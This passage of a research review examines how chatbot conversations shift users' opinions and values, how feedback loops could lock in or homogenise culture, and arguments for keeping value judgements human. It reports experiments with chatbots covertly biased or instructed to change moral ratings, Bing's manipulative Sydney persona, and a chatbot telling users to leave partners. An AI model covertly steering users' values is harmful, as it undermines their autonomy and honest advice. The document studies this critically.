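The results are reassuring about companies inserting messages into conversations about other things, but less so about moral advice. A user who asks every evening whether her husband is treating her badly raises the subject herself, which gives the chatbot regular opportunities to influence her. In a smaller experiment during the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was secretly biased towards praising it. Their attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and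 the shift was 0.10 when measured again three weeks later.

The main experiment also tested only a chatbot that argued against people's existing views, whereas the chatbot used by the daughter with the job offer praised an ambition she already had. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* gives some reason to doubt that such praise would have much effect. In that study, AI systems tried to strengthen or weaken participants' views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could increase it. Years of praise for a personal ambition could still have a different effect from one conversation about housing policy.

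### How long the effects last

Most of the effects in these experiments appeared within minutes of a conversation, and the few follow-ups suggest that much of the change fades. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants 5 to 10 months later. Among those who replied about policies, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. If the 21-point shift in opinion on basic income faded as quickly as the AI's effect on policy views, about 3 points would be left.

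The Hong Kong study *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring a lasting change in values. Its 53 participants rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each participant then discussed some of the scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. The chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had judged an act harshly, and for strictness if they had judged it mildly. A second chatbot made neutral conversation about other scenarios.

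On a nine-point scale, the harsh ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and to 6.8 about two weeks later. Among the 26 people in the follow-up who had also given mild ratings, the mild ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of the scenarios from the neutral conversations hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. The researchers infer from this that nobody noticed the manipulation, but they did not report asking participants whether the chatbot had been trying to persuade them.

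The design makes the size of the change hard to judge, because the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. But ratings in the neutral condition averaged close to the midpoint, so movement from the two ends could have cancelled out without changing the average.

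A changed rating, like a changed political opinion, doesn't necessarily mean that a person's values have changed. If participants had come to care less about fairness, they might also have wanted milder punishments, but the chatbot's arguments for leniency had no significant effect on the punishments they chose.

No published study has measured whether chatbots cause lasting change in what people care about. Researchers would have to follow people for years to see how they spend their time and money, whom they look after and what they give up. They would also need a comparison group that used chatbots little or not at all, and such people are becoming harder to find. Even a clear difference between the groups would not show whether the change was good or bad. A man who spends more time with his children after a year of talking to a chatbot may have thought hard about what it said, or may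 only be doing as it told him. To tell which, researchers would have to ask him for his reasons and see whether he could change his mind when someone gave him better ones.

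## When machine output feeds back into shared culture, 2025 to 2026

People who talk to chatbots also talk to each other, write, and raise children. A change in values too small to measure in one user could therefore matter if millions of people changed in the same direction and passed the change on. A society could also lose the ability to revise its values even if each member kept it. For example, a woman might examine her views honestly but never meet a good objection to them, because her friends, her newspaper and her children's teachers had all consulted similar models.

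### Culture and its human carriers

The best-known version of this worry is "gradual disempowerment", a term Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced in January 2025. They argued that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because none of them could run without people. Employers needed workers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures depended on people to create, choose and pass on stories, songs and rules. If machines take over these roles, people could lose influence over all three without any machine seizing power.

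The argument about culture borrows from the study of evolution. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) explains that ideas and customs compete to spread, and that those that harm their holders tend to disappear once they undermine the communities that sustain them. *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, a blog post by a member of Kulveit's group, gives an example. In 1856 and 1857, many Xhosa people in southern Africa killed their cattle because of a prophecy that the dead would rise and bring better herds. Tens of thousands starved, and hardly anyone holds the belief today. Machines do not starve when an idea in their output harms people, so a harmful idea could last longer in a culture that machines mostly produce and pass on.

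This check was never very strong. Slavery and foot-binding lasted for centuries, partly because the people who maintained them were not the ones they harmed most. The check still works to some extent, since a machine-made song becomes popular only if people want to hear it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress has continued since January 2025, so the more doubtful assumption is that people will let machines take over cultural as well as technical roles.

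Sahoo divides those roles into producing works, selecting which works reach an audience, and taking part in the conversations through which people test their values. Sahoo considers culture more dangerous to lose than the economy or the state because people might not notice the loss. They know when they can't find work, but they would judge a change in culture by wants that culture itself forms. Benson's fashion-conscious student had the same problem. Because this problem also makes Sahoo's claim hard to test by asking people, Sahoo proposes that governments track measurable signs, including the variety of values in AI output, and that assemblies of citizens set binding limits before any drift occurs.

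### How a loop could fix values in place

In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an emotionally volatile and manipulative persona called Sydney. Sahoo recounts that conversations with Sydney soon appeared in news articles and social media posts, the kind of text developers use to train later models, and that researchers could easily get other companies' models to behave similarly. Sydney's output had apparently reached those models through what people wrote about it. Only a chatbot's manner spread in this case, but human values could spread the same way.

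Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that such a loop could lead to value lock-in, where one set of values becomes fixed and people can no longer revise it. A model learns beliefs from its users, repeats them back to them, and then learns again from the people it has influenced. Removing machine-written text from the training data would not be enough to break this loop because, as *The social consequences of AI delegation* points out, the people who wrote the remaining text might have formed their views with a model's help.

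Qiu and colleagues give a mathematical condition for lock-in. In their setup, one model and *N* − 1 users all estimate an unknown quantity. Each user gathers her own evidence and talks only to the model. The model gives each user's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the model's opinion a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's opinion as much as one's own. Users treat the model as an independent source, but its answer already includes what they told it. They count their own evidence twice and become overconfident, and the model then learns from their overconfidence.

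Each round trip from the model to its users and back multiplies the weight of an old opinion by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is below 1, the old opinion's influence fades and new evidence eventually leads everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, old opinions gain weight faster than new evidence can arrive, and the probability that the group settles on the truth is zero. With 100 users (*N* = 101) and λ₁ and λ₂ both at 0.1, the factor is 1. With both at 0.12, it is 1.44, and after ten round trips an early opinion carries about 38 times its original weight.

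A chatbot can have hundreds of millions of users and still not meet this condition because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If a model simply averages its users' opinions, λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1), so the number of users cancels out and lock-in requires λ₂ to be above 1, meaning that users would have to trust the model more than themselves. Sharma's study of Claude conversations found people who did, but they were rare.

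The proof also assumes that there is a true answer, so a moral realist can apply it directly to values. Someone who thinks there are no moral facts cannot call the resulting values false, but could still object that a society's values would depend on which opinions happened to be common when the loop began.

### A loop that exaggerates the majority

An invented example shows a simpler way for a loop to change a society. Suppose that a share *p* of people hold some value, such as putting family before career. In each round, 70% of a person's view comes from what she already thought and 30% from a model. The model exaggerates the majority by returning

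*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

If 60% of people hold the value at the start, the model returns about 69%. The new share is 0.7 × 60% plus 0.3 × 69%, or about 63%. In the next round the model returns 74% and the share rises to 66%. After ten rounds it is about 95%, although nobody has offered a new argument for the value.

If the model returned *p* unchanged, the share would stay at 60% after any number of rounds. If it understated the majority and returned 55%, the share would fall to 58.5%. So the majority grows in this example because the model exaggerates it, and reliance on the model affects only how fast it grows. Whether real models exaggerate is an empirical question.

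### Do real models exaggerate?

*Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares the answers a model tends to give to an opinion question with its description of how a population would answer. The model's own answers cluster too heavily on one or two options, while its description is closer to the real spread of human opinion. A user who asks a chatbot for its view may therefore hear an exaggerated consensus that she would not hear if she asked what people think.

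Researchers have also used language models to simulate survey respondents. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) found in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* that the simulated respondents' preferences varied far less than those of real people, with 0.4% to 10.5% of the human variance in the main comparisons. The models could still reproduce the most prominent political divisions.

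Less variety does not always mean a larger majority, however. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) compared simulated and real answers to a question about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety. In the real survey, 43% of respondents had a great deal of confidence, but three models put only 5%, 14% and 28% in that group and shifted answers towards the middle option. A conventional statistical predictor's answers also varied too little. If chatbots gave their users the same impression of public opinion, they would weaken a strongly held view rather than amplify it.

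The most prominent evidence on open-ended questions comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave more than 70 models 100 questions with many possible good answers and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, the answers seemed to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

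Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found the evidence weaker than it looked. Answers that expressed different ideas often scored as highly similar because they responded to the same request. In a new test with 15 models, 80.5% of metaphors for time mentioned a river, but many less common comparisons also appeared, and time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested. Prompts that asked for variety produced more of it. Most importantly, Jiang's team had not collected human answers for comparison. The river is an old metaphor for time, and without those answers nobody can tell whether models use it more often than people do.

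### Are users becoming more alike?

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, arranged them in a tree by similarity, and measured variety by how closely related the concepts in users' messages were. In their main analysis, which covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion, variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5.

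The researchers also examined the website's switches to newer versions of the models. On their main measure, variety began to decline faster after each of the three switches they could study. A separate analysis of the most active 1% of users showed the same direction of change on six measures, but only two were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. People may use a new version for different things because it is good at different tasks. The logs also record only what people asked about, not what they believed, so two users who ask about abortion add the same concept to the data even if they disagree.

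Experiments on writing give firmer evidence. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarises studies from 2024, including one by Doshi and Hauser in which readers rated AI-assisted stories as more creative, but the stories were more similar to each other. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that variety falls further as more people work with the same AI agent.

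How people use AI makes a large difference to how much variety is lost. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), people wrote metaphors with different kinds of AI help, and most of the loss of variety occurred when the AI supplied the ideas. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, ran two randomised trials in which everyone could use AI. Participants rewarded for originality produced more varied writing and copied less of the AI's text than those rewarded for quality alone. Students who want only a good mark may likewise have little reason to avoid obvious ideas.

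For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. About half of those 55 relied on it heavily. The heavy users' essays resembled each other, and the share that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people without a chatbot. Essays by people who used the chatbot lightly or not at all were much like those written without access to one. But participants chose how much to use it, and those with no strong opinion about money may have been the most likely to let it write for them.

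A second test in the same paper avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars and had three models revise them. The students' own revisions had changed the essays in different directions, while the models' revisions moved them all in a similar direction. Some of the models' revisions changed an essay's conclusion even when the models were asked only to correct the grammar. The test shows that models can make texts more alike whoever wrote them, but it does not show that the students would adopt the revised opinions.

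Some of the change also began before chatbots. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) trained software to guess scientists' native languages from their English papers. The software's scores dropped by 10 to 12 percentage points over the period studied. The largest drop came around 2016, when machine translation improved sharply. The drop after chatbots arrived was not statistically significant.

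The most direct evidence on values comes from *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), in which 200 Americans advised people facing real dilemmas. One dilemma resembled that of the daughter with the job offer, involving a better-paid job in another city and a partner who preferred to stay. Before advising on their second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. All participants completed a questionnaire about their own values after each dilemma.

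Talking to a chatbot moved participants' priorities towards personal values such as achievement by 0.31 to 0.43 points more, on a six-point scale, than reading the summary did. This difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which participants handled without AI. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that participants came to rank their values in the same order or to give more similar advice, although the study could have missed a modest effect. By the end, however, chatbot users differed less from one another than summary readers did in how strongly they favoured some values over others.

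These results do not fit the invented example. On average, participants began by giving more weight to social values than to personal ones, so a model that exaggerated the majority view should have pushed them further towards social values. The chatbots pushed them towards personal values instead. A push in a fixed direction could also change a culture, but only if its effects accumulated, and this effect faded within a single session.

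### Printing, rival models and unfamiliar values

Printing and broadcasting also standardised culture, and societies went on revising their values. *The social consequences of AI delegation* accepts that print created a loop in which books shaped what readers thought and readers' tastes shaped what was worth printing. It argues that chatbots differ because the loop can take months instead of generations and runs through private conversations. A faster loop gives reformers less time to notice a change and organise against it. The conversations' privacy is an easier problem to address, since companies hold records of them. Qiu and colleagues suggest that companies use their own chatbots to run randomised studies of the loop.

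Competition between models might also preserve variety. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) found that when models learn repeatedly from model-generated text, differences between them reduce the damage. This benefit grew with each round, although a single shared model could do better in the short term. That short-term advantage is a problem for a market, because customers usually buy the model that works best today. Rival models also have to differ in the relevant way, and in Rahman's experiment the products of three competing companies moved people's values in nearly the same direction.

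In a simulation in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), writers kept more of their variety in the long run when models were more personalised, with each learning more from its own user. Qiu and colleagues reply that personalisation only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Both can be right, because if people each heard their own opinions repeated, society would keep its variety but individuals would find it harder to change their minds.

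*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which deals mainly with decisions such as hiring, argues that reliance on one algorithm need not be a disaster, because people can improve a shared algorithm and may use its output in different ways. Likewise, a developer who discovers that a chatbot gives cruel advice could correct it for everyone at once. But someone first has to recognise the advice as cruel, which would be less likely if everyone had learned what counts as cruelty from the same chatbot.

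Finally, models can introduce people to values they would never have encountered at home. *The social consequences of AI delegation* suggests that AI might increase variety by giving marginalised people access to information and alternatives. A teenager in a village with one church can ask a chatbot how Buddhists or atheists think about death. Models are better at describing the range of human opinion than at reflecting it in their own answers, so she will probably learn more by asking what different people believe than by asking what is true.

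## The case for keeping judgements of value human, 2023 to 2026

A teenager who asks a chatbot what different people believe about death keeps the final judgement for herself. Some writers think she has to, because machines cannot judge what is valuable. Others think she should keep it even if a machine could judge well. Progress in AI could refute the first view, but most of the reasons for the second do not depend on the first being true.

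### Can a machine judge value?

Vaughn Tan, who writes about strategy and innovation, argued in January 2023 that machines do not make meaning and that any meaning in their output comes from people. Tan defined making meaning as deciding or recognising that something is worth pursuing. An image generator can draw a panda on a bicycle because people have labelled many pictures of pandas and bicycles, and a chatbot can describe a good life because many people have written about one. People also chose the chatbot's training data, designed its training and wrote its prompts.

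But people borrow most of their values too, so borrowing alone cannot separate them from machines. Tan argued that people also differ in having self-directed intention. A person can see what everyone around her values and decide otherwise, like an artist who keeps making work that nobody seems to like, or the people who rejected racial segregation in the American South. When a machine does something unexpected, Tan argued, its builders either intended it or made a mistake.

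The fact that people built a machine does not prove that it has no intentions of its own. People do not choose the brain and upbringing that produce their intentions, but those intentions are still theirs. Tan accepted that nothing magical separates people from computers and that later machines might make meaning. Tan's claim was about the models of 2023, so it needs testing again as models change.

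Mathematics could test the claim that programs borrow all their judgements of value from people. *AI working within norms, AI working on norms*, a blog post on how to divide up tasks for AI, points out that most true statements are of no interest, so mathematicians have to decide which ones are worth proving. In the early nineteenth century, for example, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky thought it worth finding out what geometry would look like if Euclid's rule about parallel lines were false. A program that proves a theorem set by someone else has not made that kind of judgement. If programs regularly chose problems that mathematicians only later recognised as important, the claim would be hard to maintain.

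In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) dated 15 May, Pope Leo XIV (2026) denied that AI has a moral conscience. He wrote in paragraph 99 that AI systems have no experiences and no body, do not feel joy or pain, do not mature through relationships, and do not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean.

Only evidence that a machine had experiences would count against the pope's main point. More capable AI would not, because a system could pass every test of moral reasoning without feeling anything. Researchers do not agree on what evidence of machine experience would look like.

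A machine without experiences might still give good advice. Couples ask Catholic priests about marriage, although most priests have never married. A priest has at least loved people and suffered losses, while a model has only other people's descriptions to work from, so it may miss things. But a book can contain sound moral advice without having a conscience, even though it cannot regret having misled its reader. The passage on conscience therefore bears more on who can be responsible for a judgement than on who can get it right.

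### Choices with no answer to look up

Suppose a woman could become a lawyer or a philosopher. Law offers her financial security, and philosophy offers intellectual excitement. After long thought, she judges that neither career would be better for her overall. It seems to follow that they are equally good, but Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, argues that they may not be:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
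2. The legal career would be better with a slightly higher salary than without it.
3. Even with the higher salary, the legal career is not better than the philosophical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, the better-paid legal career would have to be better than the philosophical one.
5. So the two original careers are not equally good.

Chang calls such options "on a par". They differ in value, but the difference does not favour either of them.

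Chang uses a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie to answer the objection that the woman just doesn't know which career is better. Someone who has tasted both is the authority on which tastes better to her now, so she isn't missing any information. She may prefer neither, agree that whipped cream improves the pie, and still not prefer the pie with cream to the sorbet.

Careers are less clear, because nobody has that kind of authority over how a career will turn out. Chang replies that people can be certain enough for practical purposes, as someone on her way to work can be that she turned off the kitchen lights. Even so, a machine with good forecasts might show that one career was better all along, and as AI improves, some choices that now look hard may turn out to have been ill-informed.

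Joseph Raz held instead that the options in some hard choices cannot be compared at all, and other philosophers think it can be indeterminate which option is better. Chang objects that these accounts would make the choice arbitrary, whereas it seems irrational to pick a career by flipping a coin. But both accounts also imply that there is no winner for a machine to find, so the case against looking up the answer does not require Chang to be right about parity.

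The ranking shown to the daughter with the job offer illustrates how software can miss a hard choice. With a weight of *w* on career, the job scored 3 + 6*w* and staying scored 9 − 5*w*. The totals tie only when *w* is 6/11. At that weight, slightly better pay that raised the job's career score from 9 to 9.1 would put the job first. The program can therefore represent a tie, but not a choice that would still be open after a small pay rise.

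A designer could instead have the program try every weight between 0.4 and 0.7. Staying wins 7 to 5.4 at a weight of 0.4, and the job wins 7.2 to 5.5 at 0.7. The same small pay rise changes neither result, so the program could report no ranking.

Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents built to optimise several objectives cannot identify hard choices. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, accepts that some sophisticated designs allow for options that a machine cannot compare. She says the machine may pick at random between those options, but not between options that are on a par. She wants machines to recognise hard choices so that people can take part in making them. This is easier for a chatbot, which can say that a choice is close, than for a program that has to produce a score. But chatbots don't always do so, and Claude told some users outright to leave their partners.

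Chang also explains how someone can choose when neither option is better. Some reasons come from facts outside a person's will, such as the security of a legal career. When these reasons are on a par, the person can create another by committing to a feature of one option. Someone who commits to intellectual excitement may then have most reason to become a philosopher, while someone else in the same position could commit to security and have most reason to become a lawyer. Unlike a promise, this kind of commitment doesn't need anyone else's acceptance, and the person can withdraw it at any time.

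Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, reports her view that no machine can exercise this power for a person. That is plausible, since a commitment made by someone else would not be the person's own. But Chang does not say that people have to commit. They can also drift into an option because it is easy or will please their parents. Since neither option is worse, drifting is rational too.

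Letting a chatbot pick between two such careers seems to be another way of drifting, so Chang's argument does not show that it is irrational. She told Cherwell only that drifting "would be a shame". In *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, she gives the example of a woman who commits to Harry and so makes him the best person for her to spend her life with. A woman who drifts into living with him misses this, and he remains on a par with Tom or Dick. But a woman who read a chatbot's recommendation and then committed to it would miss nothing.

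Chang welcomes much help from machines, such as a careers app that could tell people how often others like them had succeeded as lawyers or graphic designers. She thinks it is too late to forbid machines to make choices for people, because algorithms already select people's news and decide whether they qualify for mortgages. Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* draws on her work to argue that whether to delegate a decision to a machine depends on how the choice is structured and which values are involved, not on how much is at stake.

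### Who answers for the judgement

Leo XIV takes a stricter position on high-stakes decisions. On 30 October 2026 he addressed participants in a meeting about AI organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute. The participants included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute. In the speech, published as *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), Leo said that decisions about life, liberty and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human control. He also urged states to take steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

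Leo opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, he warned that this could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm to confront "a faceless entity". Companies are already legal persons, and often faceless, so the problem is not new. But a company that could blame a legally separate chatbot would have one more way to avoid paying for the harm.

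People harmed by a decision need someone who can explain it, admit a mistake and put it right. Weizenbaum had the same concern, but a person does not have to make each judgement to address it. A hospital could let a program choose treatments and name a doctor to answer for the results. Leo was right to ask for informed control, because the doctor might otherwise sign whatever the program recommended. Someone who cannot explain a decision can take the blame for it but cannot defend it or learn from it.

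The argument from responsibility is weaker for private choices. If the daughter stays at home because a chatbot told her to, she still made the decision, and her brother will ask her why. That gives her a reason to understand her decision, but not necessarily to make it without a machine.

### Who controls a moral machine

Paragraph 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas* holds that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people determine its morality. This objection applies even to a chatbot that gives excellent advice. Its owners could change the advice next month, and users who rely on it would have no say. Outsiders also need a way to check whether the advice is as good as the owners believe.

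The objection is to control by a few, not to machines, so it would apply equally to a small group of editors who told a whole country how to live. It would be much weaker if people used many different models that they ran and adjusted themselves, although those models could still replace their users' judgement.

This is odd coming from a pope, because few people have more influence over other people's morality, and ordinary Catholics cannot vote on an encyclical. The church could answer that popes pass on and publish a morality they did not invent, and that Catholics must ultimately follow their own consciences. AI companies also publish guidelines, but they can rewrite them whenever they like. Yet the church tells Catholics to form their consciences with its teaching, so it does not leave the matter entirely to them.

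The irony does not refute the argument, because concentrated power can be dangerous no matter who warns about it. But people who accept paragraph 107 should apply it to churches as well as to companies.

Leo XIV said that people already know many of the principles that should guide AI but lack effective institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. He called for shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI. But the hardest disputes are often about what the principles are or how they apply, and institutions would need a fair way to settle those too.

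### The case under three views of value

Moral realists have little reason to rule out good moral judgement by machines, because if moral truths exist, a machine might discover them. As a realist, Leo cannot say that machines have nothing to discover, but he could say that some moral truths are accessible only to someone with lived experience, or that people should also understand and follow the truth for themselves. Chang's argument is compatible with realism because it could be a fact that neither career is better. A machine could report that fact, but the woman would still have to make the commitment herself.

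A moral realist still cares about responsibility and power, but would also give great weight to correct advice. If a few people controlled a machine that had proved far better than anyone else at moral questions, a realist would have to weigh the harm its advice could prevent against the danger of giving those people so much influence.

Subjectivists think moral claims report the speaker's attitudes. Tan took a similar position in a later note. She distinguished questions that have the same answer for everyone, such as 5 + 3, from questions such as whether someone prefers apples to pears or whether it is acceptable to buy blood diamonds. Tan held that the second kind has no correct answer independent of the person reasoning about it, so a machine cannot approve of something on that person's behalf.

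But subjectivism supports the case less than this suggests. If a person's values are her attitudes, a machine with enough data about her might report them more accurately than she can. And attitudes she got from a feed would be as much hers as the ones they replaced.

Tan's two examples also seem to differ. People can ask someone who buys blood diamonds for her reasons and show that those reasons are bad, but it would be strange to do this with someone who likes pears. *AI working within norms, AI working on norms* argues that many questions people call subjective have standards, which people revise by argument. Feminist critics, for example, explained how earlier scholars had excluded women writers, and so changed which books universities taught. A machine that only matched each reader's existing tastes would have missed these arguments.

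Constructivists think that value depends on what people would endorse from their own standpoint. If a value is a person's own because she would endorse it after careful reflection, a program could in principle work out what she would endorse, and might even do so better than she could when tired or upset. Constructivism therefore supports keeping the judgement human mainly in versions like Christine Korsgaard's, which require the person to actually do the reflecting.

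Chang objects to theories that make the will the only source of practical reasons. Unless the will is adequately limited, she argues, people could give themselves reasons to maim and murder. Her own theory combines reasons people find with reasons they create. The facts rule out becoming a hired killer, for example, and the will has a role only where the facts leave more than one option open. Chang thinks this happens often, even in choosing a hairstyle or a toaster oven. On this theory, people could rely on a machine's answers to some moral questions and still have many choices to settle for themselves.

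### What keeping it human could require

None of the arguments requires people to make every value judgement themselves. Hardly anyone could live that way, and the requirement would prevent people who know that their own judgement is poor from deferring. Chang's argument concerns only hard choices, and even in those she allows people to drift.

A looser requirement is that people can still revise their values and stop using the systems that influence them. A user could see and correct what an assistant had recorded about her values, get advice elsewhere, and leave without losing her records or contacts. This would protect her ability to give up a commitment that no longer suited her. But these options would do little for someone who never thought of using them, just as an official's power to overrule a program does little if she approves everything it produces. People would also need practice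 in judging for themselves.

Societies could also set standards for AI systems in public, through legislatures, citizens' assemblies or international bodies. This addresses the problem of power better than an individual right to leave, because someone who switches chatbots still has no say over the values of the new one. But a government that controlled the moral views of every chatbot could be more dangerous than a company that controlled one. Public standards seem safer when they govern how systems treat people than when they determine what people should care about. For example, they could require a system to hand hard choices back to the user. Even so, public standards might not prevent someone from letting an approved chatbot plan her whole life.

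### *Full-Stack Alignment* and richer models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment*, a December 2025 paper whose many co-authors include Philipp Koralus, proposes changing AI systems and the institutions that shape them at the same time, so that both are built around what people value. In its opening example of how values get lost, a user wants meaningful connection, but a platform records her engagement, its owner counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. A recommender that served the platform's goals more faithfully would not help her, which is why the paper proposes changing the institutions as well.

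It criticises two common ways of representing values. Preference rankings show what people choose but not why. Someone who ranks her career above her relationships looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. Written principles can give reasons, but may leave too much open to interpretation. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model told to "be helpful" might supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers.

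The paper's alternative is "thick models of value", which specify what counts as a value and how values relate to one another, without fixing which values people should hold. The paper compares this to a grammar, which restricts the form of sentences but leaves people free to say what they like. For example, a model might count something as a value only if a person sees it as part of living well, which would exclude wealth she wants only as a means to something else.

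A thick model could also represent how values improve. If honesty and tact conflict, a person might adopt the broader value of respect, which explains when each should come first. A system that recorded such reasons might distinguish a considered change of mind from one caused by pressure. If a user said she wanted to live healthily, an assistant might ask whether she cared about energy and enjoyment before optimising her medical measurements.

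The paper's main case study is Moral Graph Elicitation, an earlier method that draws partly on Chang's work. A language model interviewed participants about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asked what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some participants first wanted the chatbot to tell her not to do it because the Bible says so, but later mentioned chances to consult trusted mentors and ways of connecting the choice to her own faith and conscience.

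Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one value rather than another in a given situation. The researchers combined these judgements into a graph to identify the values the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win. This suggests that people would accept the method, though a fair procedure can still select a mistaken value.

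The interviews may also have changed the values they were meant to record. A believer who says that the Bible forbids abortion may mean exactly that. If the method records her concern as access to mentors, it replaces obedience to God with something closer to personal reflection. A grammar of values is not neutral if it treats her first answer as a slogan and the later one as her real value.

The same risk arises whenever a machine helps people state what they care about. *Full-Stack Alignment* warns that in long conversations it becomes hard to tell a user's own preferences from suggestions she has merely accepted. It lists as an open question how to distinguish moral assistance from subtle manipulation. It also acknowledges that thick models of value are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

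The paper's economic proposals face Nguyen's objection to metrics. AI intermediaries would bargain on behalf of large groups of consumers and pay companies according to how much they contributed to those consumers' flourishing, as defined by the consumers' own values. This could be a better incentive than viewing time, but companies would try to raise whatever measure of flourishing the contract used. The paper recognises the need for measures that resist manipulation but does not yet supply them.

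The political proposals would give machines a larger role. Because AI may act faster than human regulators can respond, the paper suggests AI representatives that would negotiate using structured models of what their constituents value, and give reasons that people could audit. But if a town's representative accepted a new road that required demolishing homes in return for jobs, residents might learn of the bargain only afterwards. Those who wanted to keep their homes would need a way to overturn it before demolition began.
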